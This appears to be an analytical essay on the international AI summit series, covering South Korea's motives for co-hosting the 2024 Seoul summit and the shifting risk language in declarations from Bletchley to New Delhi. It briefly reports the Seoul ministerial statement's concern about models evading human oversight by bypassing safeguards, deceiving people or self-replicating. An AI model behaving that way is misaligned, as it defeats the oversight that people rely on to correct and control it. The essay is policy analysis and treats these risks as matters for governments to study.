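The Bletchley summit could start a series only if someone held another. The UK government said the follow-up meetings would ensure "an enduring legacy". In the government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, looked forward to building on the "Bletchley effect".

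Co-hosting also let Britain keep an equal share in chairing the summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led the leaders' session with Yoon, and Donelan led the ministers' meeting with Lee, while Seoul received the guests. The date gave AI companies a deadline for reporting on their Bletchley promises, and gave the scientists working under Yoshua Bengio an occasion to publish the first version of their international report on AI safety. British ministers did not list these as reasons for wanting a partner, so this is an inference from how the two governments divided the work.

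Sunak got little publicity from the summit. He called a general election on 22 May, the summit's second day, and Dods Political Intelligence judged in *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* that the announcement overshadowed the summit.

### Three events in two days

| Event | Date and form | Who ran it | Main guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' session | 21 May, by video | Yoon and Sunak | Leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia; heads of the UN, EU and OECD; selected companies |
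| Ministers' meeting | 22 May, in Seoul | Lee and Donelan, through their two ministries | Ministers and senior officials from a larger group of countries, China among them |
| AI Global Forum | 22 May, in Seoul | South Korea's foreign ministry | Ministers, companies, academics and civil society |

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* counts two conferences: the joint summit, which included the leaders' session and the ministers' meeting, and South Korea's own forum. All three events had mostly the same participants. As at Bletchley, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

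The forum, whose agenda Korea did not have to agree with London, shows most clearly what the Korean government wanted. In *Opening Remarks* (2024), Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul described it as a way to advance the vision of digital ethics that Yoon had set out in Paris the year before. He spoke about disinformation, digital surveillance and military AI, and warned that differing national rules make compliance harder for industry. He did not mention AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Cho called Korea "a leading producer of both AI software and hardware" and argued that this qualified it for a special role in governing the technology. Companies at the forum adopted a Seoul AI Business Pledge, which covered the equal sharing of AI's benefits as well as its safe development, according to the Korea Times article *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at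 Seoul forum* (2024).

The arrangement also gave the science ministry and the foreign ministry an event each. That may have been a sensible division of labour or a bargain between two ministries that both wanted responsibility for the subject.

Expectations for the Seoul summit were low. *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (Coulter, 2024), published three weeks beforehand, compared the mostly virtual event unfavourably with Bletchley, which had drawn a crowd of leaders and executives. Daily Sabah (2024), carrying the same Reuters report, added that Google DeepMind would not confirm its attendance, that Mozilla was concentrating on Paris, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had declined because an injury made flying difficult. CSIS said afterwards that attendance and news coverage had fallen, but thought this normal for a "mini summit".

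### A country used to hosting

South Koreans traditionally described their country as a "shrimp among whales", a small nation with little control over the great powers around it. Brookings's *South Korea as a global pivotal state* traces how that self-image changed. South Korea's economy overtook those of Australia, the Netherlands and India in 1994, and the country joined the OECD, the club of rich economies, in 1996. In 1998 its foreign minister, Hong Soon-young, said that it must stand as "an Asian power and a middle power".

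President Lee Myung-bak, who governed from 2008 to 2013, acted on this identity by seeking to host international meetings and institutions under the slogan "Global Korea". Seoul held the G20 summit in 2010, the first outside the G7 countries, and as chair helped advance talks on giving China and developing countries more weight in the International Monetary Fund. It held the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012. The board of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in poorer countries, chose the Korean city of Songdo for its headquarters.

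By 2024, South Korea had made something of a habit of taking over meetings that friendly governments had started. The United States held the first Nuclear Security Summit, and Seoul held the second. President Joe Biden started the Summit for Democracy, and South Korea hosted the third one in March 2024, two months before the AI summit. It was also preparing to take over the military AI summits from the Netherlands that September. Officials who have done this several times know how to run a summit and probably need less persuading to host another. It is therefore doubtful that South Korea needed a reason specific to AI to co-host the Seoul summit.

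### The global pivotal state

Yoon's election campaign introduced the phrase "global pivotal state" in January 2022. It described a South Korea that took on responsibilities well beyond the Korean peninsula and promoted freedom and democracy. The phrase also distinguished Yoon from the outgoing president, Moon Jae-in, whom he portrayed as timid and preoccupied with North Korea.

Brookings identifies three elements in the programme: liberal values, greater strategic relevance, and a larger contribution to global public goods. Only the first was really new. Yoon used the word "freedom" at least 30 times in his inaugural address, and his government joined a United Nations effort to debate China's treatment of the Uyghurs, which earlier governments had usually kept quiet about. His first foreign minister, Park Jin, said that South Korea, once a "rule-taker", was becoming a "rule-maker".

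South Korea co-hosted the summit partly out of anxiety about its standing. A foreign ministry official told the Brookings author that the country was losing relevance compared with other American allies in the region, and that this was bad for its security. The remark fits Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis that states unsure of their international position adopt new norms most eagerly, but the official's concern for security as well as status complicates it.

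### Yoon's digital rules

Yoon was campaigning for international digital rules before anyone offered him an AI summit. He called for a new "digital order" at the UN General Assembly and New York University in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. At the Sorbonne in June 2023, he proposed an international organisation to write rules on digital ethics and suggested that the UN lead the work (Yoon, 2023, *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*).

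That September, Yoon returned to New York University with the principles of a Digital Bill of Rights: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. In *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol* (Yoon, 2023), he offered the document as the world's "compass" for the digital era. He wanted governments to treat access to digital technology as a human right, and promised 30 million dollars to improve access in Southeast Asia. He also wanted them to remove ineffective regulations that hold back innovation.

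Yoon repeated this message at the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, The Korea Times reported in *Yoon to attend global AI safety summit by videoconference* (2023) that he would call for global rules and an organisation to oversee them. According to the science ministry, he used his session to present the Digital Bill of Rights and offer support for a new body under the UN.

This history makes the decision to co-host much less surprising, because Yoon had a finished set of principles and was looking for places to promote them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that hosting lets midsized countries present their domestic policies as templates for others. Its example is South Korea's year chairing APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. A two-day summit offers far less time to promote a policy, but the Digital Bill of Rights was plainly meant as a model for other countries.

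The dates are less helpful for understanding Yoon's views on risk. When he spoke in Paris of "a failure to control related processes and results", he meant unclear ownership of works that people create with AI, although the phrase sounds like the loss of control that worries AI safety researchers.

### A seat near the G7

The leaders' session in Seoul was close to a G7 meeting with a few additional participants, and South Korea found that group attractive. Moon had attended a G7 summit as a guest in 2021, and Yoon did the same at Hiroshima in 2023. *Beyond the Pivot* (Novotná, 2025) describes the country as a "G7 Plus" partner and says that Yoon's government presented contact with the G7 as part of becoming a global pivotal state. Through the G7, Seoul can talk to European governments and Japan on fairly equal terms without the obligations of a treaty.

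Analysts disagree about whether South Korea sought to join the G7. Novotná thinks it became a regular partner without pursuing formal membership. JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute, reported in 2025 that Yoon's government had explored joining. The AI summit is compatible with both accounts. South Korea briefly chaired a meeting of G7 leaders, who adopted a declaration supporting the G7's Hiroshima process on AI.

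If South Korea co-hosted the summit to gain standing, it most likely wanted to impress the G7 governments. The evidence for this predates the summit, so it does not depend on who praised the summit afterward.

### Recognition as an AI power

Korean officials openly linked hosting to national standing. The science ministry headed its report on Bletchley with the claims that the trip had reaffirmed South Korea's position as a "powerhouse" in AI and that hosting would make it a global leader in discussions of AI norms. On 7 November 2023 Lee Jong-ho told reporters that the country would do its utmost to become the centre of those discussions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*.

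The day before the summit, the presidential office's science and technology chief, Park Sang-wook, said he expected leadership on AI norms to raise South Korea's global influence and help it become one of the world's top three AI countries, or the "AI G3". The Asia Business Daily reported the briefing in *Presidential Office*.

Park and Lee wanted a different kind of standing from Norway's. They wanted people to see South Korea as both responsible and technologically strong, and they treated leadership on rules as a step towards a higher place in the industry. In social identity theory, this is closer to competition on an existing measure than to creativity. The claim is also riskier for a country without a frontier developer, because outsiders can check it.

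The idea that South Korea co-hosted the summit for prestige has two problems. First, a shared, mostly virtual "mini summit" offered little prestige, and France had already secured the grander event. South Korea accepted anyway, though the addition of an in-person meeting and a separate forum made its role more visible. Second, the ministries' press releases are weak evidence of motive, because they were written for voters and journalists at home and would probably have claimed a triumph whatever the reasons for taking part.

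Outside analysts have reached the same explanation with less evidence. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, writes that France and South Korea agreed to host so as not to be "left behind", but cites nothing from either government to support this. *South Korea's middle power diplomacy faces a harder test* (Pearls and Irritations) attributes about two decades of Korean norm-building to a wish for status and influence. That interpretation is reasonable, but it concerns the general policy rather than the November 2023 decision.

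### Promotion of Korean industry

Lee told the Bletchley summit that countries should secure reliable and safe AI "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", as The Korea Times reported in *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). In private meetings there with the EU, Britain, Saudi Arabia and others, his delegation said that South Korea favoured minimal regulation to avoid slowing the industry's growth.

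He also promoted low-power AI chips as a way to reduce AI's electricity use. South Korea is one of the world's main producers of the memory chips that AI systems need. Six months later, the ministers in Seoul adopted a statement that incorporated the Korean position on energy-efficient AI and semiconductors, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. This is the most direct link in the record between a Korean commercial interest and a summit result. Samsung and Naver, a Korean internet company that develops its own models, were also invited, alongside Google and OpenAI.

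The connection between norms and business predates the summit. In September 2023, the Asia Business Daily described the digital-rights campaign as partly a way to create favourable conditions for Korean universities and companies (*Yoon Announces Five Principles of Digital Rights Charter*). Four months after the summit, Yoon launched a presidential committee to make the country one of the top three in AI (South Korea's Office of the President, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors*, 2024). The committee came too late to explain the decision to co-host, but it suggests that Park's talk of a "G3" was more than publicity.

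Still, industrial interests explain how South Korea used the summit better than they explain why it wanted to host one. If the government had only wanted to sell chips, it could have held a trade fair. Seoul had also hosted the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012, when the country had no comparable AI industry to promote.

### Ties with Washington and London

Yoon called the American alliance the "central axis" of Korean foreign policy. According to Brookings, the foreign ministry's North American bureau, rather than its Asian one, led the drafting of his Indo-Pacific strategy. The science ministry described the Bletchley summit as a follow-up to a British-American summit in June 2023, so Korean officials understood that Washington also had a stake in the summit series. In Seoul, Yoon praised the United States and Britain for leading on AI safety (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon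 Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*).

Later in November 2023, Yoon and Sunak signed an agreement on a closer partnership, published as the UK government's *The Downing Street Accord* (2023). It lists co-hosting the mini summit among many other items, including joint patrols to enforce sanctions on North Korea, a planned memorandum on defence, cooperation on semiconductors and a scheme for young people to work in each other's countries. Britain also promised to strengthen the partnership "through the G7". For Yoon's government, co-hosting was an easy way to contribute to a relationship that offered a good deal in other areas.

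But even before the leaders signed the accord, the British government had announced at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host the summit. Officials were probably preparing both at once, so the summit may have been part of the bargain, though neither government has said so. The accord shows that the two governments saw the summit as part of their partnership, but not that the partnership was the reason for it.

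There is even less evidence that the United States had a role in choosing South Korea. In *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) argue that Seoul aligns with the United States on AI to make Korean suppliers hard to replace and so gain bargaining power. Their argument is persuasive about chips, but it rests largely on events from late 2025, such as an agreement between the two governments to cooperate on AI hardware, models and standards, and Nvidia's pledge of 260,000 processors to Korea. None of these events could have influenced a decision made two years earlier.

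South Korea also had aims of its own, beyond being a loyal ally. Yoon's proposed UN organisation was his own project and was not part of the plan Britain announced at Bletchley. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes a cautious effort to engage China, which South Korea needs as a trading partner. A presidential official attributed China's absence from the leaders' session to discussions among Bletchley participants rather than to any South Korean objection. The official may have been trying to avoid offending China, which a government acting mainly to please Washington would have had less reason to do.

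### Domestic politics

Yoon had political reasons to host summits. His approval rating stayed below 40 per cent, his party lacked a majority in the National Assembly, and South Koreans rated him slightly higher on foreign policy than on other issues. A president can also host foreign leaders without a vote in the Assembly, where his government's AI bill was stuck when the summit opened.

However, the timing does not fit an electoral motive. South Korea held parliamentary elections in April 2024, and the summit took place on 21 and 22 May. Ministers hoping to win votes with the summit would have tried to hold it a few weeks earlier, and the original six-month deadline gave them a good excuse to do so.

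Critics at home had also begun to attack Yoon's diplomacy. He travelled abroad almost every month in 2023, which required an extra $24.8 million. He campaigned hard to bring the 2030 World Expo to Busan, but the city lost to Riyadh in November by 119 votes to 29. The Korean delegation had lobbied for Busan in its meetings at Bletchley. This is good evidence for the access motive, since the delegation used an AI summit to pursue unrelated business, much as Norway's foreign minister did when raising salmon with the Americans.

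Korean governments of both main parties have valued this kind of diplomacy. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, became president in June 2025 after the National Assembly impeached Yoon and the Constitutional Court removed him. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, notes that Lee dropped the phrase "global pivotal state" but kept an outward-looking diplomacy, and that his government planned to emphasise AI when it hosted the 2025 APEC summit. Yoon's own troubles may have made the AI summit more welcome to him, but this is an inference, since officials would be unlikely to write such a motive down.

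### Worry about frontier AI

South Korea endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and some of its officials took the technical side seriously. After Bletchley, the science ministry promised to carefully study safety testing and research institutes. Before the Seoul summit, a senior presidential official told reporters to expect noticeable progress in defining the risks and how to assess them (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). President Yoon announced a Korean AI safety institute in his opening remarks.

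In those remarks, Yoon warned of a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He said that safety meant protecting the well-being of society and preserving democracy. He had named almost the same dangers in New York eight months earlier. Between the two speeches, participants at the Bletchley summit spent two days discussing biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but this seems to have changed his account of the problem very little.

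Korean officials explained many times between November 2023 and May 2024 why the country was hosting the summit, and they usually talked about leadership, norms and growth. A government moved mainly by frontier risk would normally have mentioned it in those explanations. Yoon's public statements show only what he chose to say, and he might reasonably have left subjects such as biological weapons to the experts. Officials at the science ministry could also have been more worried than he was. Still, while concern about AI safety in a broad sense is well documented, there is little evidence that concern about catastrophe was a reason for hosting.

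### Innovation and inclusivity

*About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government, lists the joint summit's three official priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity. Inclusivity meant sharing AI's benefits fairly within and between countries. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity so that participants could discuss AI's benefits and its risks "in a balanced manner".

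Innovation and inclusivity fit easily with the Yoon government's existing policies. Innovation was already one of the five principles in the Digital Bill of Rights, and inclusivity overlaps heavily with fairness and solidarity. Daum, in *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, linked the summit to Yoon's initiatives in New York and Paris. The science ministry had begun looking for extra agenda items within a week of Bletchley, so the additions were not a late concession to guests. They also suited South Korea because it had tried to mediate between rich and poor states at the G20 in 2010.

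South Korea and Britain share responsibility for the agenda. The British government called its approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation", and Sunak and Yoon signed a joint newspaper article that set out all three priorities. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper comparing the two countries, finds that their approaches to AI diverged because of domestic preferences and different ways of hedging between great powers. Even so, they seem to have had little trouble agreeing on this agenda.

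The leaders who discussed inclusivity on 21 May came from the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and none represented a developing country. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia had taken part at Bletchley, but the guest list for the leaders' session was as narrow as it had been there. If the main purpose had been to widen participation, expanding that list was the obvious step. Yoon's government seems to have cared more about adding its themes to the agenda than about who discussed them, which fits well with a wish for recognition from the G7.

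Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS thought the complaint had "some merit". A government worried mainly about catastrophe would have had little reason to spend scarce summit time on growth and access. But the summit still addressed safety, and ten countries and the EU agreed there to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. South Korea could pursue its own themes and still deliver the safety summit that Britain wanted, partly because neither required anyone to give up much.

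## How did the wording on catastrophic risk change from host to host?

Governments agreed on five joint texts at the first four summits. Their warnings about frontier AI became more specific between November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024, and then stopped. Neither text agreed since Seoul contains the word "severe" or "catastrophic", although AI systems became much more capable over that period.

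| Text | Host | Who accepted it | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | "severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons and from models able to "evade human oversight" |
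| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | None; "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | 90 countries and two organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | None; "potential security aspects" |

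None of the five texts is a treaty, and governments "signed" them only in a loose sense. Britain listed the countries "represented" at Bletchley, and India listed those "endorsing" its text.

### Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses the strongest adjective in the series, "catastrophic", for the harm that the most capable models could do. The governments that agreed to it gave two possible causes, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means systems that do not do what people want. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

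The declaration was only partly about catastrophic risk. The warning comes in the fourth paragraph, after passages on AI's benefits and on more familiar problems such as bias and privacy. The word "inclusive" occurs six times, and governments agreed to consider the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. South Korea and Britain later made innovation and inclusivity official priorities, giving more prominence to themes already in the declaration.

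The declaration also committed governments to little. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies that could differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The text does not define catastrophic harm or describe what a dangerous model could do. That probably made it easier for the United States and China to accept the same text. New Zealand, which was not at Bletchley, joined in October 2024.

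### Two texts in Seoul

The Seoul summit produced one text from leaders and one from ministers, and the two differ so much that treating them as a single "Seoul agreement" is misleading. Both are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", recognised a "broad range of risks", and said that developers of frontier AI had a particular responsibility. They did not describe any risk as severe. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes that might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and exchange tests.

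The ministers' statement of the following day contains the most detailed account of catastrophic risk that governments have agreed on at any of the summits. The ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

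"Severe" is a milder word than "catastrophic", but the ministers' text is more demanding because it concerns testable abilities. Ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without added safeguards, and they hoped to develop proposals in time for the Paris summit. They accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries. This promise was easy for most of them to make because they had no frontier developer.

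It is unclear why the leaders left out the severe risks that their ministers included a day later. They may have wanted a short political text and left the details to the ministers. President Yoon put his name to the leaders' text, and his science minister, Lee Jong-ho, co-chaired the meeting that adopted the ministers' text.

### What China accepted

China accepted the Bletchley Declaration, including the sentence on catastrophic harm. The Seoul hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting, and it joined neither the statement adopted there nor the other Seoul text. It later accepted the texts from Paris and New Delhi.

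China has therefore accepted the strongest adjective but not the most detailed description of the danger. It may have objected to the passages on thresholds or outside evaluation, but its absence from the ministers' statement does not prove this. Brazil and Ireland, which were also at Bletchley, are missing from the statement too, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The EU, which includes Ireland, was on the list.

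The smaller group without China had already met at Bletchley, before the Seoul summit. On the second day there, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government published the result in *Safety Testing* (2023) as a chair's statement, a summary by the host that guests do not sign. The Seoul leaders referred to that statement in their annex.

### Paris and the two refusals

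France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and its text a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but about 60 countries signed. The statement's priorities included wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, good working conditions and less environmental harm. The signatories also supported a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both UN projects.

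The Paris statement covered safety in one short paragraph. The signatories agreed that benefiting from AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", such as disinformation. Ministers had promised proposals on thresholds for the Paris summit, but the statement's main text doesn't mention them. Governments could still work on thresholds elsewhere.

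Two countries that had hosted or strongly supported the earlier summits then refused to sign. The American government published no list of objections, but Vice President JD Vance explained its general position in a speech on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A government with those views had little reason to sign a text about inclusive, sustainable AI and UN-led governance. Donald Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe AI on his first day back in office.

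The British government gave almost the opposite reason. Its spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions that AI raises for national security. Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

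The British explanation may have been incomplete. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about governance than the Paris text and only a vague passage on security. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, refusing the Paris text and endorsing the New Delhi one. Two cases do not establish a pattern, and a new government might have lowered its expectations of summit texts. Still, neither country can have refused the Paris text because of alarming language about catastrophe, since the text contained none.

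### Did Washington remove the warning?

The dates only partly support an obvious explanation for the Paris wording, the American turn away from safety language. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all the EU's member states had voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. A version circulated on 7 February, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has almost exactly the same safety paragraph as the final text. Vance's speech therefore came too late to have caused any cuts to that paragraph.

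France's drafters may have weakened the wording in advance to make it easier for the Trump administration to sign. If so, it didn't work, because the United States did not sign. But France had started to move away from safety before Trump won the election. The Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024 already refers to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title while Biden was president and with his government's knowledge.

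### New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. The version of the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The word "voluntary" appears ten times, usually before the name of a new platform, charter or set of principles.

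A sentence in the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" looks like a remnant of the original warning. At Bletchley, governments declared that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Indian drafters were probably working from the British text, and if so, they changed "risks" to "security aspects" and "especially urgent" to "important".

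This wording also predates the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February 2026, has an identical passage on security and otherwise differs from the final version only in spelling and grammar. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was expected on Friday but emerged late on Saturday. The delay did not change the substance, but it may have helped India collect more signatories.

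News reports disagree about how many governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, mainly because the list kept growing. Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The ministry's later list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 90 countries.

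The United States rejoined the summit process by endorsing a text that contained no safety language. The American shift away from the word "safety" was partly a change of vocabulary. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the government's AI Action Plan a month later still called for testing frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Britain had similarly renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both governments could therefore easily endorse a text that used the word "security" and left out "safety".

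### Who supplied the words?

Hosts had the most influence over the general theme. The British government had worked out its concerns before the Bletchley summit. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak had given a speech about terrorists using AI to build chemical or biological weapons and about humanity losing control of the technology. India's influence is even easier to see, since the declaration from its summit opens with a Sanskrit principle, translated there as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

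In Seoul the two hosts probably contributed different parts of the wording. MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024) reports that Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI, and these are the priorities in both texts. The wording on severe risks seems to have come from Britain. Neither Yoon nor his foreign minister mentioned biological weapons or loss of control in their speeches at the summit, whereas the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists these dangers first among the summit's results, and innovation and inclusivity third. The UK government had also announced beforehand that its director of AI policy, Imran Shafi, and the prime minister's adviser on AI, Henry de Zoete, would lead the preparations. The governments have not published the drafts, so this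 division of labour is an inference from what each emphasised in public.

Technical researchers seem to have supplied some of the wording. The ministers wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a phrase the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, was using in 2023 for a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to new circumstances. AI companies used similar language about severe risks and thresholds in the voluntary commitments they announced the day before the ministers' statement. The interim scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio was another possible source, but its contributors disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The ministers were similarly careful, and asked for more empirical data on models that can act with little supervision.

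Allies also added passages. The Seoul leaders supported the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers that Japan had promoted as chair of the G7 in 2023, and acknowledged its "Friends Group" of supporting countries. France's partners in Paris accepted references to the African Union's AI strategy and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Negotiators often include such references because endorsing another country's project is an easy way to win its agreement.

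South Korea's acceptance of the severe-risk wording is therefore weak evidence that its government had reached that view on its own. If the wording came from the British government and technical researchers, South Korean officials only had to leave it in.

### Emulation

A government can adopt the language of catastrophic risk through emulation, which means copying a respected state's agenda because that state appears to know what it is doing. The government need not believe what it copies or want anyone's admiration. Officials who must produce a policy on an unfamiliar subject look for a competent country that already has one. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations are most likely to imitate one another when they are uncertain, and few governments in 2023 were certain about frontier AI.

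Emulation differs from belief because the copying government has not examined the claim for itself. Unlike the pursuit of standing, it needs no audience. A ministry that borrows a British definition to save time would do so even if nobody found out. In practice, emulation is close to what social identity theorists call mobility, in which states adopt the practices of higher-ranked states to join them, but its purpose is to decide what to do rather than to gain rank.

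The ministers' statement in Seoul is the most likely example of emulation. Britain and the United States had safety institutes working on model tests by May 2024, but most of the 27 governments could not check whether a model could copy itself without permission. They still agreed that this could pose a severe risk. Some of them probably relied on Britain's judgment, which can be reasonable. People accept a doctor's diagnosis in the same way, and may later come to understand and believe it.

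Later hosts kept the format of the earlier summits, in which a host gets governments to issue a declaration and companies to make promises, but they changed the content. At Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At New Delhi, they made the similarly named New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains that one of the two New Delhi promises was to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. The other was about evaluating models in many languages. India dropped the part about dangerous capabilities, which it would have kept if it had been emulating Britain's agenda.

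Emulation therefore explains the behavior of the guests at Seoul better than that of the hosts in Paris and New Delhi. France and India each used their summit to promote a different subject, as we would expect from a government that wants to control the agenda or get credit for a new idea.

### Why five texts prove little

Of the 27 countries whose ministers described severe risks in Seoul, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which the word "risk" does not appear. South Korea endorsed all five texts. Since mostly the same countries accepted such different wording, the changes must come largely from the drafters and the few governments able to insist on deletions. A typical signature is evidence of little more than a government's willingness to tolerate the text.

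A government can worry about biological weapons and still endorse a declaration about access to computing power, so the change in wording does not show that the signatories were insincere at Seoul or had changed their minds by New Delhi. EU member states' silence on catastrophic risk in Paris would be a bad guide to their policy, because the EU had a binding law with special duties for models that pose systemic risk when they accepted the text.

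The wording also did not simply follow the technical evidence, since the warnings disappeared as models became more capable. If governments had been reporting their honest assessment of the danger at each summit, we would expect the warnings to have stayed or grown stronger. Officials may have decided that safety institutes and intelligence agencies were better places for the subject, in which case the summit texts reflect decisions about venue as well as beliefs about risk.

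The number of countries involved cannot fully explain how the wording changed. Larger groups usually agree on vaguer wording, and the number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. But the smallest group, the leaders at Seoul, produced a text with no severe-risk language, while a group almost three times as large produced the most detailed one.

There are too few cases to separate the remaining causes. Between Seoul and Paris, the host changed, the guest list more than doubled, Britain and the United States elected new governments, and the organisers renamed the event. Any of these could explain why the warning was dropped. France's choice of title suggests that the host's preferences were enough to start the change, and the American position after January 2025 gave later hosts a reason not to reverse it. This account is plausible, but the five texts are also consistent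 with several others.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss government has not published a draft declaration, but the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The priorities include the word "safe" again but do not mention severe or catastrophic risk. They are closer to Seoul's leaders' declaration than to its ministers' statement.

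Some of the Swiss reasons for hosting resemble the Korean ones. UVEK (2026), the federal department responsible for communications, has released its paper advising the cabinet on whether to volunteer. The paper's case for hosting begins with the summits' growing political and geopolitical importance. It is better evidence of motive than a speech because officials wrote it to help ministers decide. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reports that the government wanted to present the country as a dynamic centre of research and innovation and to make human rights one focus of the summit. An event listing carried by the Social Science Research Council, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, goes further and describes Switzerland as "both a global AI leader and a constructive bridge-builder".

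The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, and it has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda. It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. That is a small sum for a rich country, so the decision to host is not strong evidence of how much the government cares about any particular subject.

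Swiss ministers have so far named dangers other than catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News article, presented avoiding catastrophic harm as part of the question before the meeting. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is preparing the 2027 summit, told delegates to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments concerned with human rights online, so his list may reflect the coalition's interests more than his own.

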